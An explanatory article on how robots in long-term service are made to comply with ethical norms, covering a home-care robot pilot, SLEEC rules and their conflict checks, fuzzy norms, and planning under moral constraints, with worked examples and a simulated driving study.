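# Ethical compliance in robots that work among people for months or years

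## What ethical compliance means for a robot that stays in service

A robot is ethically compliant when its behaviour satisfies a stated set of norms. A norm is a moral, legal or social standard that obliges, forbids or permits some conduct in stated circumstances. In the field of machine ethics, philosophers and engineers try to build moral constraints into machines that act without a person directing them. Much of that work concerns single hard decisions, such as the trolley problem. But a robot that helps in a home, or a car that drives itself, makes small decisions all day and has to follow its norms for as long as it runs. Roboticists use the term long-term autonomy for a machine's ability to operate for weeks, months or years in changing surroundings with little expert help.

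A care robot might find its user lying on the kitchen floor, ask whether to call for emergency support, and be told not to. The user may be right, since it is his home and he may have only slipped and be about to get up. He may also be confused, or have a broken hip that he hasn't noticed yet. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses this situation as a running example, with a prototype robot that assists a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It writes both the duty to call and the user's veto as rules with deadlines of a few minutes. A clear "no" from someone who may not be thinking straight is harder to handle than silence. If the user doesn't respond, the robot can rely on a timer, as the four-legged robot in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) does when it asks the user to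 confirm that he is safe and enters an emergency mode if he doesn't confirm in time.

A self-driving car on a street where pedestrians may appear from between parked vehicles has to choose a speed. Driving faster gets the passenger home sooner but leaves less room to stop if somebody steps out. On most trips nobody does, but the car takes a modest risk with strangers' safety on every block, even when there is no emergency and no one is giving orders. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, treats this sort of driving as a planning problem in which the car completes its task while following an ethical framework, and tests the idea in simulation.

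### A care robot in New Hampshire

Home robots in 2026 do much less than the fallen-user case requires. Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, have a wheeled robot they call Robbie, a Stretch 4 made by the Californian company Hello Robot. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash, and Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair. The robot spends much of the day at its charging station and rolls out several times to prompt Brian to eat, drink or exercise (O'Brien, 2026, *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, Associated Press). It asks a yes-or-no question and, if the answer is yes, plays an exercise video on its screen. A care protocol on the couple's wall lists the routines, including medicine reminders. Prompts to wash start only after Brian has gone into the bathroom.

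More is at stake than the mild-looking norms these reminders raise, because Brenda now leaves her husband alone with the robot while she buys groceries or plays mahjong. For an hour or two, it may be the only thing in the flat that could notice a fall.

The University of New Hampshire laboratory that runs the trial puts considerable human effort into it. In November 2025 it had pilots of about six months each under way with five families. Momotaz Begum, the project's technical lead and a computer scientist, told Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, that every new participant brought new technical challenges, and that the machine was "a research prototype maintained by graduate students, not a consumer-ready product". Her remark concerns an earlier set-up, because the Stretch 4 came out only in May 2026. Still, although O'Brien gives a price of nearly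 $30,000, Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page lists the robot as not yet for sale for individual use, and the company sends engineers and an occupational therapist with the robot in its own small home pilot. Downs, in *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, interviewed two households in the New Hampshire project. The robot gave frequent reminders and eased the carers' load, though it did not work at the level of a human caregiver, and Downs lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support among the study's limitations. O'Brien's story includes a photograph of a robot bringing someone a drink in the university's lab; according to the caption, an engineer was operating it.

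The researchers call their home robots fully autonomous, which is fair in the sense that the robots move about and start their routines without an operator, but there are still people around to help them. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review of field deployments, recommends quick controls for caregivers so that caregivers depend less on technical staff. Today's home robots can therefore operate for months, as long-term autonomy requires, but not yet with little expert help. Any compliance with norms they achieve is partly due to the people who look after them.

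### Norms, and what complying with them leaves out

Norms come in three modes. An obligation requires an act, a prohibition rules it out, and a permission leaves it open. Each mode can be defined in terms of the others, at least in the simplest logics of duty. Forbidding an act is the same as obliging the agent not to do it, and an act is permitted when no norm forbids it. The fallen-user case is hard because a duty of care obliges the robot to call while respect for the user's refusal forbids the same call. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field (Nallur, 2020), defines a norm as a behavioural constraint on an agent. That definition fits obligations and prohibitions well but permissions rather badly, because nobody can violate a permission. Permissions serve as exceptions to prohibitions. For example, a car must not cross the solid line, but it may do so to get round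 a broken-down lorry. Permissions also raise the easily overlooked question of whether a robot may do anything that no rule forbids or only what some rule allows. For a robot with a camera in a bedroom, the first policy could allow far more recording than the second.

A robot's compliance is always with norms that somebody wrote down. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) separate two jobs. Society, with help from moral philosophy and law, has to work out what a machine ought to do, and engineers then have to answer "how can we make sure the machine does it?" A robot can do what its norms require and still act badly. If it must never call for help without the user's agreement, it will leave an unconscious man on the floor because he cannot agree. Breaking a rule can also be the right thing to do, as when a car breaks a traffic rule to avoid hitting a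 child. There is no agreed way to ensure that a compliant robot also acts well. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain, nor on how to validate an implementation objectively, and many researchers just check whether their system resolves a standard dilemma as they expected.

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. An *implicit* ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it to. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and an autopilot that keeps its passengers safe, neither of which contains any representation of honesty or harm. An *explicit* ethical agent represents ethical categories or principles and uses them to work out what to do. The New Hampshire robot, as O'Brien describes it, looks implicit. Its washing prompt waits until Brian is in the bathroom, and any regard for privacy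 in that timing came from the person who wrote the protocol. Charisi and colleagues describe an explicit design, in which a software agent holds a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". The agent receives each possible action labelled with the principles that action would infringe, and picks the least unethical one.

"Explicit" here means only that the program represents the principles in a form it can use, not that the machine understands them or deserves blame. (Moor reserved a further category, the full ethical agent, for beings like adult humans.) Explicit principles have a practical advantage over a long service life because an engineer can read and amend them, whereas a norm that is only implicit in the design may go unnoticed until it no longer fits.

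### States, actions and rewards

Planning research usually represents a robot's choices as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

A toy version of the fallen-user case needs four states: the user is *up*, *on the floor*, *helped* (someone has come) or *worse*. The robot has a choice only while he is on the floor, each step lasts a minute, and the episode ends on reaching any of the other three states. With invented numbers:

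| Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | up | 0.5 | +10 |
| wait | on the floor | 0.4 | 0 |
| wait | worse | 0.1 | −40 |
| call | helped | 1 | +6 |

The value of a policy from a state is the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the policy picks action a in state s, then

V(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

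where the sum runs over the possible next states. Take γ = 0.9. For the policy that always waits, the value on the floor is V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) + 0.4 × 0.9 × V. That is V = 1 + 0.36V, so V ≈ 1.56. Calling is worth 6, and the optimal policy, the one with the highest value, is to call. Now soften the penalty for *worse* from −40 to −10. Waiting rises to 4 / 0.64 = 6.25 and becomes optimal.

This calculation leaves out the user's refusal. The four states do not record it, so no policy over them can respond to it. In any MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and action (hence "Markov"), so if a norm depends on something in the past, such as a "no" three minutes ago, the state has to include it. Even if the designer adds the refusal to the state, the reward still has to put a number on overriding the man, and other terms in the reward can outweigh it. *Ethically Compliant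 Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, keeps the ethics out of the reward altogether. Its planner maximises value subject to a moral principle, a separate test that sorts whole policies into permitted and forbidden ones.

The discount factor also matters morally because it sets how much weight later harms get. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value and one a hundred steps ahead for about 0.003%. In a model with one-minute steps, a harm that arrives next month therefore has practically no weight in the sum. A γ closer to 1 gives later harms more weight, but that weight still shrinks with every step.

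### Saying when, and making it so

Many norms concern order and timing, which temporal logic can express formally. A formula is true or false of a trace, a record of what held at each moment of a run. "Always p" is true if p holds now and at every later moment, as in "the car is always under the speed limit". "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later moment, as in "the robot eventually returns to its charger". "Within" adds a deadline, so "p within two minutes" is true if p holds at some moment in the next two minutes. These operators can be combined to express more complex rules. For example, Calinescu and colleagues require their robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which becomes *always (alarm → call within two minutes)*. A run satisfies this formula if a call follows every alarm within two minutes. The deadline lets anyone with the log tell,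 two minutes after an alarm, whether the robot has kept the rule. No finite log can refute "eventually" without a deadline, since the robot might still act later.

Engineers do four things with a norm like that, and a claim that a robot "follows" it may rest on any of them. *Specification* is writing the norm exactly, so that "promptly" becomes two minutes and "alarm" means a particular signal. *Verification before use* takes a model of the robot and searches for any run in which the alarm sounds and two minutes pass without a call. If the search covers every run and finds no violation, the model complies, and so does the robot to the extent that the model describes it correctly. *Monitoring* happens in the home, where a runtime monitor starts a clock at the alarm, outputs "undecided" while the clock runs, and then reports whether the robot has met the requirement or broken it. Learning after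 the deadline that nobody called does little for the user, so *enforcement* uses a runtime enforcer to block, replace or add actions so that the robot keeps the requirement, here by placing the call itself before the two minutes are up.

An enforcer handles only the situations its rules cover. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which a humanoid robot works in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes, under nine rules drawn from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. According to the paper, the nine rules don't cover severe physical problems in a patient, which belong in the robot's ordinary mission logic. A dangerous fall would presumably be one such problem.

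### What long service changes

All of this applies to a robot that runs for an afternoon. Over months, small risks add up, because a chance of failure that nobody would mind on one drive, or on one night of watching for falls, is repeated each time the robot does the task.

Norms and people also change while the robot is in service. One man in the New Hampshire pilots asked for a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive, even though the robot was doing exactly what he had asked. Jing Wang, the project's nursing researcher, described his feeling to Sanborn as "I already know I'm able to do this." Consent in general becomes outdated in this way, and Calinescu and colleagues point out that people renew it over days or weeks, while the robot senses and decides in fractions of a second.

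Some harms build slowly. If a robot reminds a man of every meal for a year, he may stop keeping track of mealtimes himself, even though no single reminder harmed him.

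## Turning principles into rules a robot can follow

A principle such as "respect the user's autonomy" does not specify what a robot should measure or do. In the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) method, people who know the norms, such as ethicists, lawyers, carers and users, work with people who know the robot to turn each principle into rules with a trigger, a response and usually a deadline. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and Arvind, 2022) introduced the method, and *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a loop. The team identifies the principles, lists what the robot can do, drafts a rule, checks whether it clashes with the robot's capabilities, and refines it until no clash remains.

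The original example is a nursing-home robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, when it should open them anyway. Each "unless" clause is a defeater, a condition that cancels or replaces the response before it.

### From a principle to something the robot can sense

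In the current version of the process, Calinescu and colleagues start from the robot's capabilities. ALMI, their robot from the fallen-user case, also helps its user cook a pasta dish. A capability can make a norm relevant, as when a camera that detects falls raises a question of privacy. A norm can also require a capability, since a robot can do little to fulfil a duty of care if it cannot contact anyone. The list of capabilities distinguishes events, which happen at an instant (a smoke alarm, a call), from measures, which are values the robot can look up when it needs them (whether the user is busy).

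The team then draws principles from law, professional codes, ethical theory, religious doctrine and custom, and looks for a proxy for each one, something concrete that can stand in for it. The proxy for autonomy is assent. The robot's voice recognition sets the measure *humanAssents* to true if the user agrees to the call.

Much of a principle's moral content can be lost at this step. A man who says "fine, call them" to stop the robot from asking has agreed but hardly made a choice. Another man may have decided months ago, with a clear head, that he wants help after any fall, but still say no while lying on the floor. The later stages of the process check the rules against one another and the robot's design against the rules, so they reveal a bad proxy only if someone thinks of a situation in which it misleads.

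### Three rules for the ALMI robot

Calinescu and colleagues print these three rules as a sample, before any repair:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In which case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | mealtime arrives | inform the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied | remind later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm sounds | call emergency support within 2 minutes | – | – |
| R3 | someone is on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the user does not assent | do not call for 4 minutes |

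*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines exactly what deadlines and bans mean, using timed records of a run. For example, a robot breaks a four-minute ban on calls as soon as it makes one within the four minutes. Rules can also use "otherwise" to specify a fallback. Under a rule like "call the daughter within 2 minutes, otherwise call emergency support within 3", the three minutes start only when the first deadline passes, so the robot has until minute five to call emergency support.

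Even R1, the mildest of the three rules, has a gap. If the user is on the phone at one o'clock, the robot must postpone the lunch reminder, but none of the rules requires it to give the reminder later. The robot could comply without ever reminding him.

In the semantics of Feng and colleagues, the robot evaluates an "unless" condition when the rule's trigger occurs. For R3, this is when the robot detects the fall, before it has asked the man anything. So either the robot must hold back the "on the floor" event until it has asked, or the ban covers everybody who did not agree beforehand. And if the man refuses and then passes out a minute later, the robot does not re-evaluate R3 unless the fall event occurs again.

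### When a fall and a fire come together

R2 and R3 can make incompatible demands. Suppose the fall happens at minute 0 and the user refuses help, so that R3 bans calls until the end of minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *a*, R2 requires a call between *a* and *a* + 2. The robot cannot keep both rules if the ban covers that whole window, which happens when *a* + 2 ≤ 4. So any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall produces a conflict. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot has until minute 5, and it can keep both rules by waiting for the ban to end. (Somebody who may be in a burning flat then waits a minute for the call.)

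The paper's text describes a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever an alarm comes within three minutes of the fall, but its table lists the ban as four minutes. With a three-minute ban, only alarms in the first minute after the fall would cause a conflict. An alarm two and a half minutes after the fall would not cause one with either ban. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a related version of the example that allows 300 seconds after the alarm. With a four-minute ban, that would leave at least a minute for the call after any alarm that follows the fall.

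Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This works for every alarm that sounds after a single fall, since R2 allows two minutes to call and the ban uses up at most one of them. It can fail when the alarm sounds before the fall. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, R2 requires a call within 30 seconds after the fall, but the refusal bans calls for 60 seconds, so the robot must break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds only 30 seconds before the fall, the robot still has 30 seconds to call once the ban ends.

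In general, with a ban of *b* minutes and no call yet, the rules conflict when −2 ≤ *a* ≤ *b* − 2. This range is *b* minutes wide, so a shorter ban narrows it but doesn't eliminate it. The one-minute repair moves the conflict to alarms that sound between two minutes and one minute before the fall. A robot that calls as soon as an alarm sounds would avoid the conflict in those cases, but R2 doesn't require it to call that quickly.

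Repeated detections bring the problem back, and even a prompt robot can't avoid it. If a smoke alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, and a minute later the fall sensor fires again and the man refuses again, the two bans together cover the full two minutes after the alarm. A cleaner repair would make a recent smoke alarm an exception to the ban. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe the robot's implementation, but their revised R3 has no such exception, and how to rank norms is a separate question.

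### The user who cannot answer

R3 also bans the call for an unconscious man, because he cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that no feasible run of the robot includes a call for him. As printed, the ban lapses after four minutes, so a call in the fifth minute would break no rule, but no rule requires one either.

They repair this by adding a measure, *userResponsive*, and applying the ban only when the user is responsive and does not assent. If he is unresponsive, the robot must still call within four minutes. The robot therefore has to be able to ask something like "Are you okay?" and use a deep-learning perception system to detect whether he responds. If he is unresponsive but the system mistakes a voice on the radio for his, the ban applies and the robot does not call. The robot could also call against his wishes if the system misses a faint "no".

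The revised rule, R3′, combines this change with the one-minute ban. If a lucid man refuses help, the rules now allow the robot to call for it after sixty seconds. R3 was meant to respect his autonomy, but the revision made for the fire case removes most of that protection in the many falls where there is no fire.

### Four faults and the tools that find them

Feng and colleagues check a set of rules for conflict and three other faults. A rule is redundant if removing it doesn't change what the robot may do. A set of rules is insufficient if the robot can obey all of them and still do something they were meant to prevent, as with the forgotten lunch. A set is over-restrictive if obeying it keeps the robot from doing part of its job.

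Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into a form of first-order logic and gives a solver a search problem for each fault:

| Fault | The solver searches for a run that | The fault is present if it finds |
|---|---|---|
| conflict | triggers the rule and keeps every rule | nothing |
| redundancy | breaks the rule and keeps all the others | nothing |
| over-restrictiveness | shows the wanted behaviour and keeps every rule | nothing |
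| insufficiency | shows the unwanted behaviour and keeps every rule | something |

In one of their examples of over-restrictiveness, two rules require the robot to call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call, so it is gone within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers also want it to stay with a fallen user for at least half an hour, it cannot follow all three rules, though each looks harmless on its own.

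The conflict search in the table finds only rules that fail whenever anything triggers them. R2 and R3 clash only in particular situations. To find such a situation, the solver must find a history in which the robot has broken no rule but after which every possible future breaks one. LEGOS-SLEEC makes this tractable by looking for a time window in which a rule requires an action but bans on that action cover the whole window, as in the fall-and-fire case. The tool doesn't look for indirect conflicts that lack this form, so a clean result doesn't prove that the rules have no situational conflicts.

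Another approach translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for interacting processes in which an event named *tock* marks each unit of time. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time for conflicts and redundancies, so it will miss a conflict that arises only among three rules. Calinescu and colleagues credit this approach with finding the clash between R2 and R3, and the LEGOS approach with finding the problem of the unconscious user. Engineers can also use tock-CSP to check a robot's design against the rules.

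The two approaches also define conflict differently, which could matter for the repaired rules. In the tock-CSP approach, two rules conflict if no implementation can always obey both. With a single fall, a robot can obey both R2 and R3′ by calling as soon as the alarm sounds or, if a ban is already running, as soon as the ban ends, so the rules should not conflict. They still conflict under Feng and colleagues' definition, because a robot that waits 90 seconds has broken no rule but can no longer obey both once the man falls and refuses.

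Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI, a dressing robot and a forest drone. Eight of the paper's authors, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote the rules, and other authors built the tool. It analysed each rule set in less than a minute on a laptop. It found no rule that conflicted in every situation, probably because the writers had already reviewed the rules by hand. It found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 genuine insufficiencies, and the writers dismissed 6 other reported insufficiencies as spurious. The genuine faults total 68, though the abstract gives 62. ALMI's 39 rules contained three conflicts and one insufficiency.

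More than half of the faults were therefore gaps, and in 60% of the repairs the writers added a rule. The tool can search only for behaviour that somebody has described, and people have to decide whether that behaviour is unwanted. For example, the writers debated whether it would be bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

Non-engineers seem able to use the results. Kolyakov and colleagues gave a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer two versions of the tool. All four resolved faults faster with the newer version, which showed only the relevant measures (3 instead of 15 for ALMI's conflict). The evidence is weak because only four people took part, each worked on different cases with each version, and the newer version also had auto-completion.

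### What "unless" commits the robot to

Troquard and colleagues argue that the rule "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid opening them when the user is undressed, although it seems to. Following the logician W. V. O. Quine, they read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens when B is true. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A listener will infer that Ana stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely. The sentence suggests this inference in conversation, but the inference isn't part of its meaning.

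In a robot's rules, "unless" on its own only removes a duty. If the rule ends at "unless the user is undressed", the robot may still open the curtains, so its designers have to write the ban separately. The original rule does this by adding "in which case the robot does not open the curtains".

Nested clauses cause more trouble, as in the rule "when C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂". Troquard and colleagues read the second exception as an exception to the first, so C₂ matters only if C₁ is also true. Calinescu and colleagues instead have the robot follow the outermost "unless" clause whose condition is true, which seems to let C₂ apply even when C₁ is false.

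This difference does not show in the curtain rule because its second exception restores the original response. It does show in a rule for a firefighting drone from *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), whose SLEEC@run.time system applies such rules during operation. When its camera starts, the drone sounds an alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35 °C, in which case the rule requires nothing. Suppose the temperature is 40 °C and nobody is near. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, which De Sanctis and colleagues adopt, the first exception does not apply and the drone must sound the alarm. On the other reading, the heat cancels the rule and the drone has no duty. Two teams could therefore implement the same written rule and get drones that behave differently.

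Even precise rules can be slow to reason with. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even without deadlines. In the worst case, the time needed by any known general method therefore grows very rapidly as rules are added. So far, rule sets have been small enough that this has not mattered much.

### Vague words

No choice of logic tells the robot when a person is "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how far each counts as, say, "medium" or "high". Every combination of categories has a rule that assigns a distress level *D*, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. A rule's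 weight *w* is the smallest degree among its four conditions, and the overall score is the weighted average

D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If the score exceeds 0.6, the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if he is undressed.

In Assadi and Inverardi's worked example, the score is 0.635, so the curtains open. Two rules could produce that score, a medium one with weight 0.55 and a high one with weight 0.45 (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). The medium rule would then fit the user better, but the robot would still classify him as highly distressed. When only medium and high rules apply, the curtains open if the high ones have just over a third of the total weight. Assadi and Inverardi defend the 0.6 threshold by saying that "high" dominates above it, but their averaging formula does not guarantee this.

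The inputs are a bigger worry. For a 40-year-old, Assadi and Inverardi class a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and one above 180 as high. These figures match the usual exercise range and maximum for that age, so a frightened man lying still with a pulse of 120 would count as medium, the same as a jogger. Medical judgement could improve the bands, but the paper illustrates the method on one case and reports no trial with users.

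The method is more convincing for "undressed", because the user supplies the numbers. One user might give a top 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a dress 1, with a threshold of 0.8. A top and trousers together then count as dressed, and a hat and one sock do not. She can change the numbers if the robot gets it wrong, which is harder with a formula for her distress. In both cases the robot has to either act or not act, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which the vague term starts to apply.

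### The objection that morality cannot be codified

Some philosophers think that trying to turn ethics into rules misunderstands ethics. Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and gave the example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once. John McDowell, in "Virtue and Reason" (1979), argued that a mature moral outlook cannot be codified, because however careful the rules are, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. In his view, a good person sees what a situation calls for, and that perception cannot be reduced to a formula that someone without it could apply.

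Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further, holding that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Refusing help is normally a reason not to call for it. But if a man who has just hit his head insists, in slurred speech and with unusual anger, that he is fine, the refusal is itself a reason to call. If reasons generally vary in this way, adding more principles won't capture them.

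Defenders of SLEEC rules have a good reply to part of this. They are trying to codify the conduct of one machine with a few abilities in one kind of place, not all of morality. Defeaters are designed to handle reasons that count for an action in some situations and against it in others. For example, a rule can provide that refusal blocks the call unless the speech is slurred. The robot can also distinguish only a limited number of situations. Feng and colleagues' version of ALMI has 15 measures. If each were a yes or no, there would be 32,768 combinations for any trigger, and a rule set could in principle give a response for each. Rules also let people know in advance what the machine in their home will do, which has some value even if the rules are sometimes wrong.

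This seems enough to show that rules can be useful in a care home, but not that they suffice, because the finite list covers situations only as the robot senses them. ALMI's measures can be identical for a lucid man's "no" and a confused man's "no", and then no defeater can distinguish them. The designers can add a sensor, as they did for the unconscious user, but they first have to realise that the distinction matters. McDowell thought no rulebook could supply this ability to notice what matters. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports the same difficulty in engineering, where what is obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

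The reply also leaves open when to stop adding defeaters. Calinescu and colleagues quote Turing's remark themselves, and they list formal stopping criteria among the things their process still lacks. They allow a team to cancel the robot if the team cannot find a stable combination of capabilities and rules, and they count that as a good outcome. But a rule set can be stable and pass every check because nobody has yet thought of a case that would require changing it.

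## Building ethics into a planner as a constraint

A SLEEC rule applies when something triggers it, so it is little help in choosing a car's speed on a street of parked vehicles, where nothing has happened yet and the sensible speed depends on the rest of the trip. For choices like this, Svegliato and colleagues build ethics into the planner, which compares entire policies before the car sets off instead of judging one action at a time.

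Their *ethically compliant autonomous system* has three parts. The decision-making model D describes the task, usually as an MDP, and contains nothing moral. The ethical context E holds whatever information a moral judgement requires, such as a list of states the car must never enter. The moral principle ρ is the pass-or-fail test of a whole policy π described earlier, applied in that context. The planner then solves

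maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the policy's value for the task. In a shorter precursor, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), gave the task model to an engineer and the ethical context to an ethicist, so that each could change their own part without rewriting the other's.

### Planning with visit counts

A planner can't test every policy one by one. Even with 20 states and two actions there are over a million. The standard way round this uses occupancy measures. The occupancy μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot will take action a in state s, with later times shrunk by the discount factor γ. A policy determines all the occupancies, and the occupancies give back the policy, because the robot takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. Planning then becomes a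 linear program:

maximise Σ μ(s, a) × T(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′), summed over s, a and s′,

subject to

- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every s and a
- c(μ), the moral principle rewritten in terms of μ.

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, so the first constraint is bookkeeping. It makes the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. (The paper's printed objective omits the factor T, presumably by oversight.)

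If c(μ) is linear, a standard solver finds the best acceptable policy. This guarantee can be lost when norms are more complex. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which uses a home-care robot as an example, expresses norms in a probabilistic temporal logic. Its algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, which may not be the best acceptable policy.

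Svegliato and colleagues encode three ethical theories with linear constraints:

| Theory | Ethical context | A policy is acceptable if | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | a set F of forbidden states | no action it takes can lead to a state in F | T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0 for every s, a and every f in F |
| Prima facie duties | duties, a penalty φ for neglecting each, a tolerance τ | its total expected penalty is at most τ | Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a, s′) φ(s′) ≤ τ |
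| Virtue ethics | recorded trajectories of moral exemplars | in every state it does something an exemplar did there | μ(s, a) ≤ 1 if an exemplar did a in s, otherwise μ(s, a) ≤ 0 |

In the first constraint, T is positive if action a can lead from s to a forbidden state, so the product is zero only if the robot never takes a in s. If T is zero, this constraint does not limit μ. In the duties constraint, φ(s′) is the total penalty for the duties the robot neglects in s′. The penalty of the whole policy is the sum of each action's expected penalty times the number of times the robot takes it. Occupancies discount later penalties, but the paper's definition of the principle does not. In the exemplar constraint, a bound of zero rules out every action that no exemplar took.

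The constraints are not exact translations of the principles. As written, the principles apply to every state in the model, so a single state where every action is risky makes every policy unacceptable, even policies that never reach that state. The constraints apply only to states the policy visits. This is more sensible, but it leaves the robot without a planned action in any state that, according to the model, it will never reach.

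Two more definitions describe how ethics and task interact. The *price of morality* is the largest loss of value, over all states, from following the best acceptable policy instead of the best policy overall:

ψ = maxₛ |V*(s) − Vρ(s)|.

A system is *realizable* if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. If none does, the solver returns no policy, and the designers have to change the task model, change the ethical context, or reconsider whether to build the system.

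### The fallen user, solved by hand

The fallen-user example from earlier is small enough to solve on paper. Take the version in which the reward for *worse* is −10, so that always waiting is worth 6.25 and calling at once is worth 6. Suppose that the episode starts just after the man has refused help. Let x be the occupancy of waiting and y the occupancy of calling, both while he is on the floor. A wait leaves him there with probability 0.4, so

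x + y = 1 + 0.9 × 0.4x, which gives y = 1 − 0.64x.

Each wait earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 on average and each call earns 6. The value is therefore 4x + 6y = 6 + 0.16x. With no moral constraint, the planner makes x as large as it can, which gives y = 0 and x = 1.5625, so the robot always waits.

*Forbidden states.* If *worse* is the only forbidden state, the constraint is 0.1x = 0, so the robot calls at once. The value falls from 6.25 to 6, so the price of morality is 0.25, or 4%.

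*Duties.* Let the penalty be 10 if the man gets worse and 1 if the robot brings help against his wishes. Each wait then carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and a call also carries a penalty of 1, so the expected total is x + y = 1 + 0.36x. No policy meets a tolerance below 1, because waiting risks neglecting one duty and calling certainly neglects the other. With a tolerance of exactly 1, the robot must call immediately. With a tolerance of 1.36, it can reach x = 1 and y = 0.36, for a value of 6.16 and a price of 0.09. It does this by calling with probability 0.36 / 1.36, about 26%, in each minute that he is still on the floor. Choosing at random is a strange way to treat him, but it uses the tolerance exactly. Linear programs often produce mixed policies like this when a constraint is tight.

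Suppose the only exemplar is a carer who waited a minute after a fall and then called for help. She did both things in the same state, so the principle permits both, and the planner picks the policy that always waits, which the carer would never have done. To rule out that policy, the designers would have to add the minutes since the fall to the state.

The exemplar constraint, as printed, caps every occupancy at 1, so x cannot reach 1.5625 and the robot ends up with the same 26% lottery. The cap looks like a mistake, since an occupancy can be as high as 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 here. Using 1 / (1 − γ) as the bound would make the constraint match the principle.

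### What compliance costs a simulated car

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three frameworks on a simulated car crossing a small city. The speed limit is 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. After turning onto a road, the car observes light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2) pedestrian traffic and then drives at the limit, 10 miles per hour under it or 10 over it. Its reward depends only on travel time.

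The forbidden states are "hazardous" ones, in which the car is driving at high speed, and "inconsiderate" ones, in which it is driving at normal speed in heavy traffic. The car also has duties to drive smoothly and carefully. It neglects the first by driving at low speed on an empty road and the second by being in any hazardous or inconsiderate state. The penalty for neglecting careful driving is larger. Cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Proactive exemplars avoid highways and crowded places such as the school and the college.

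Prices of morality, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy, came out as follows:

| Framework | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden states | hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
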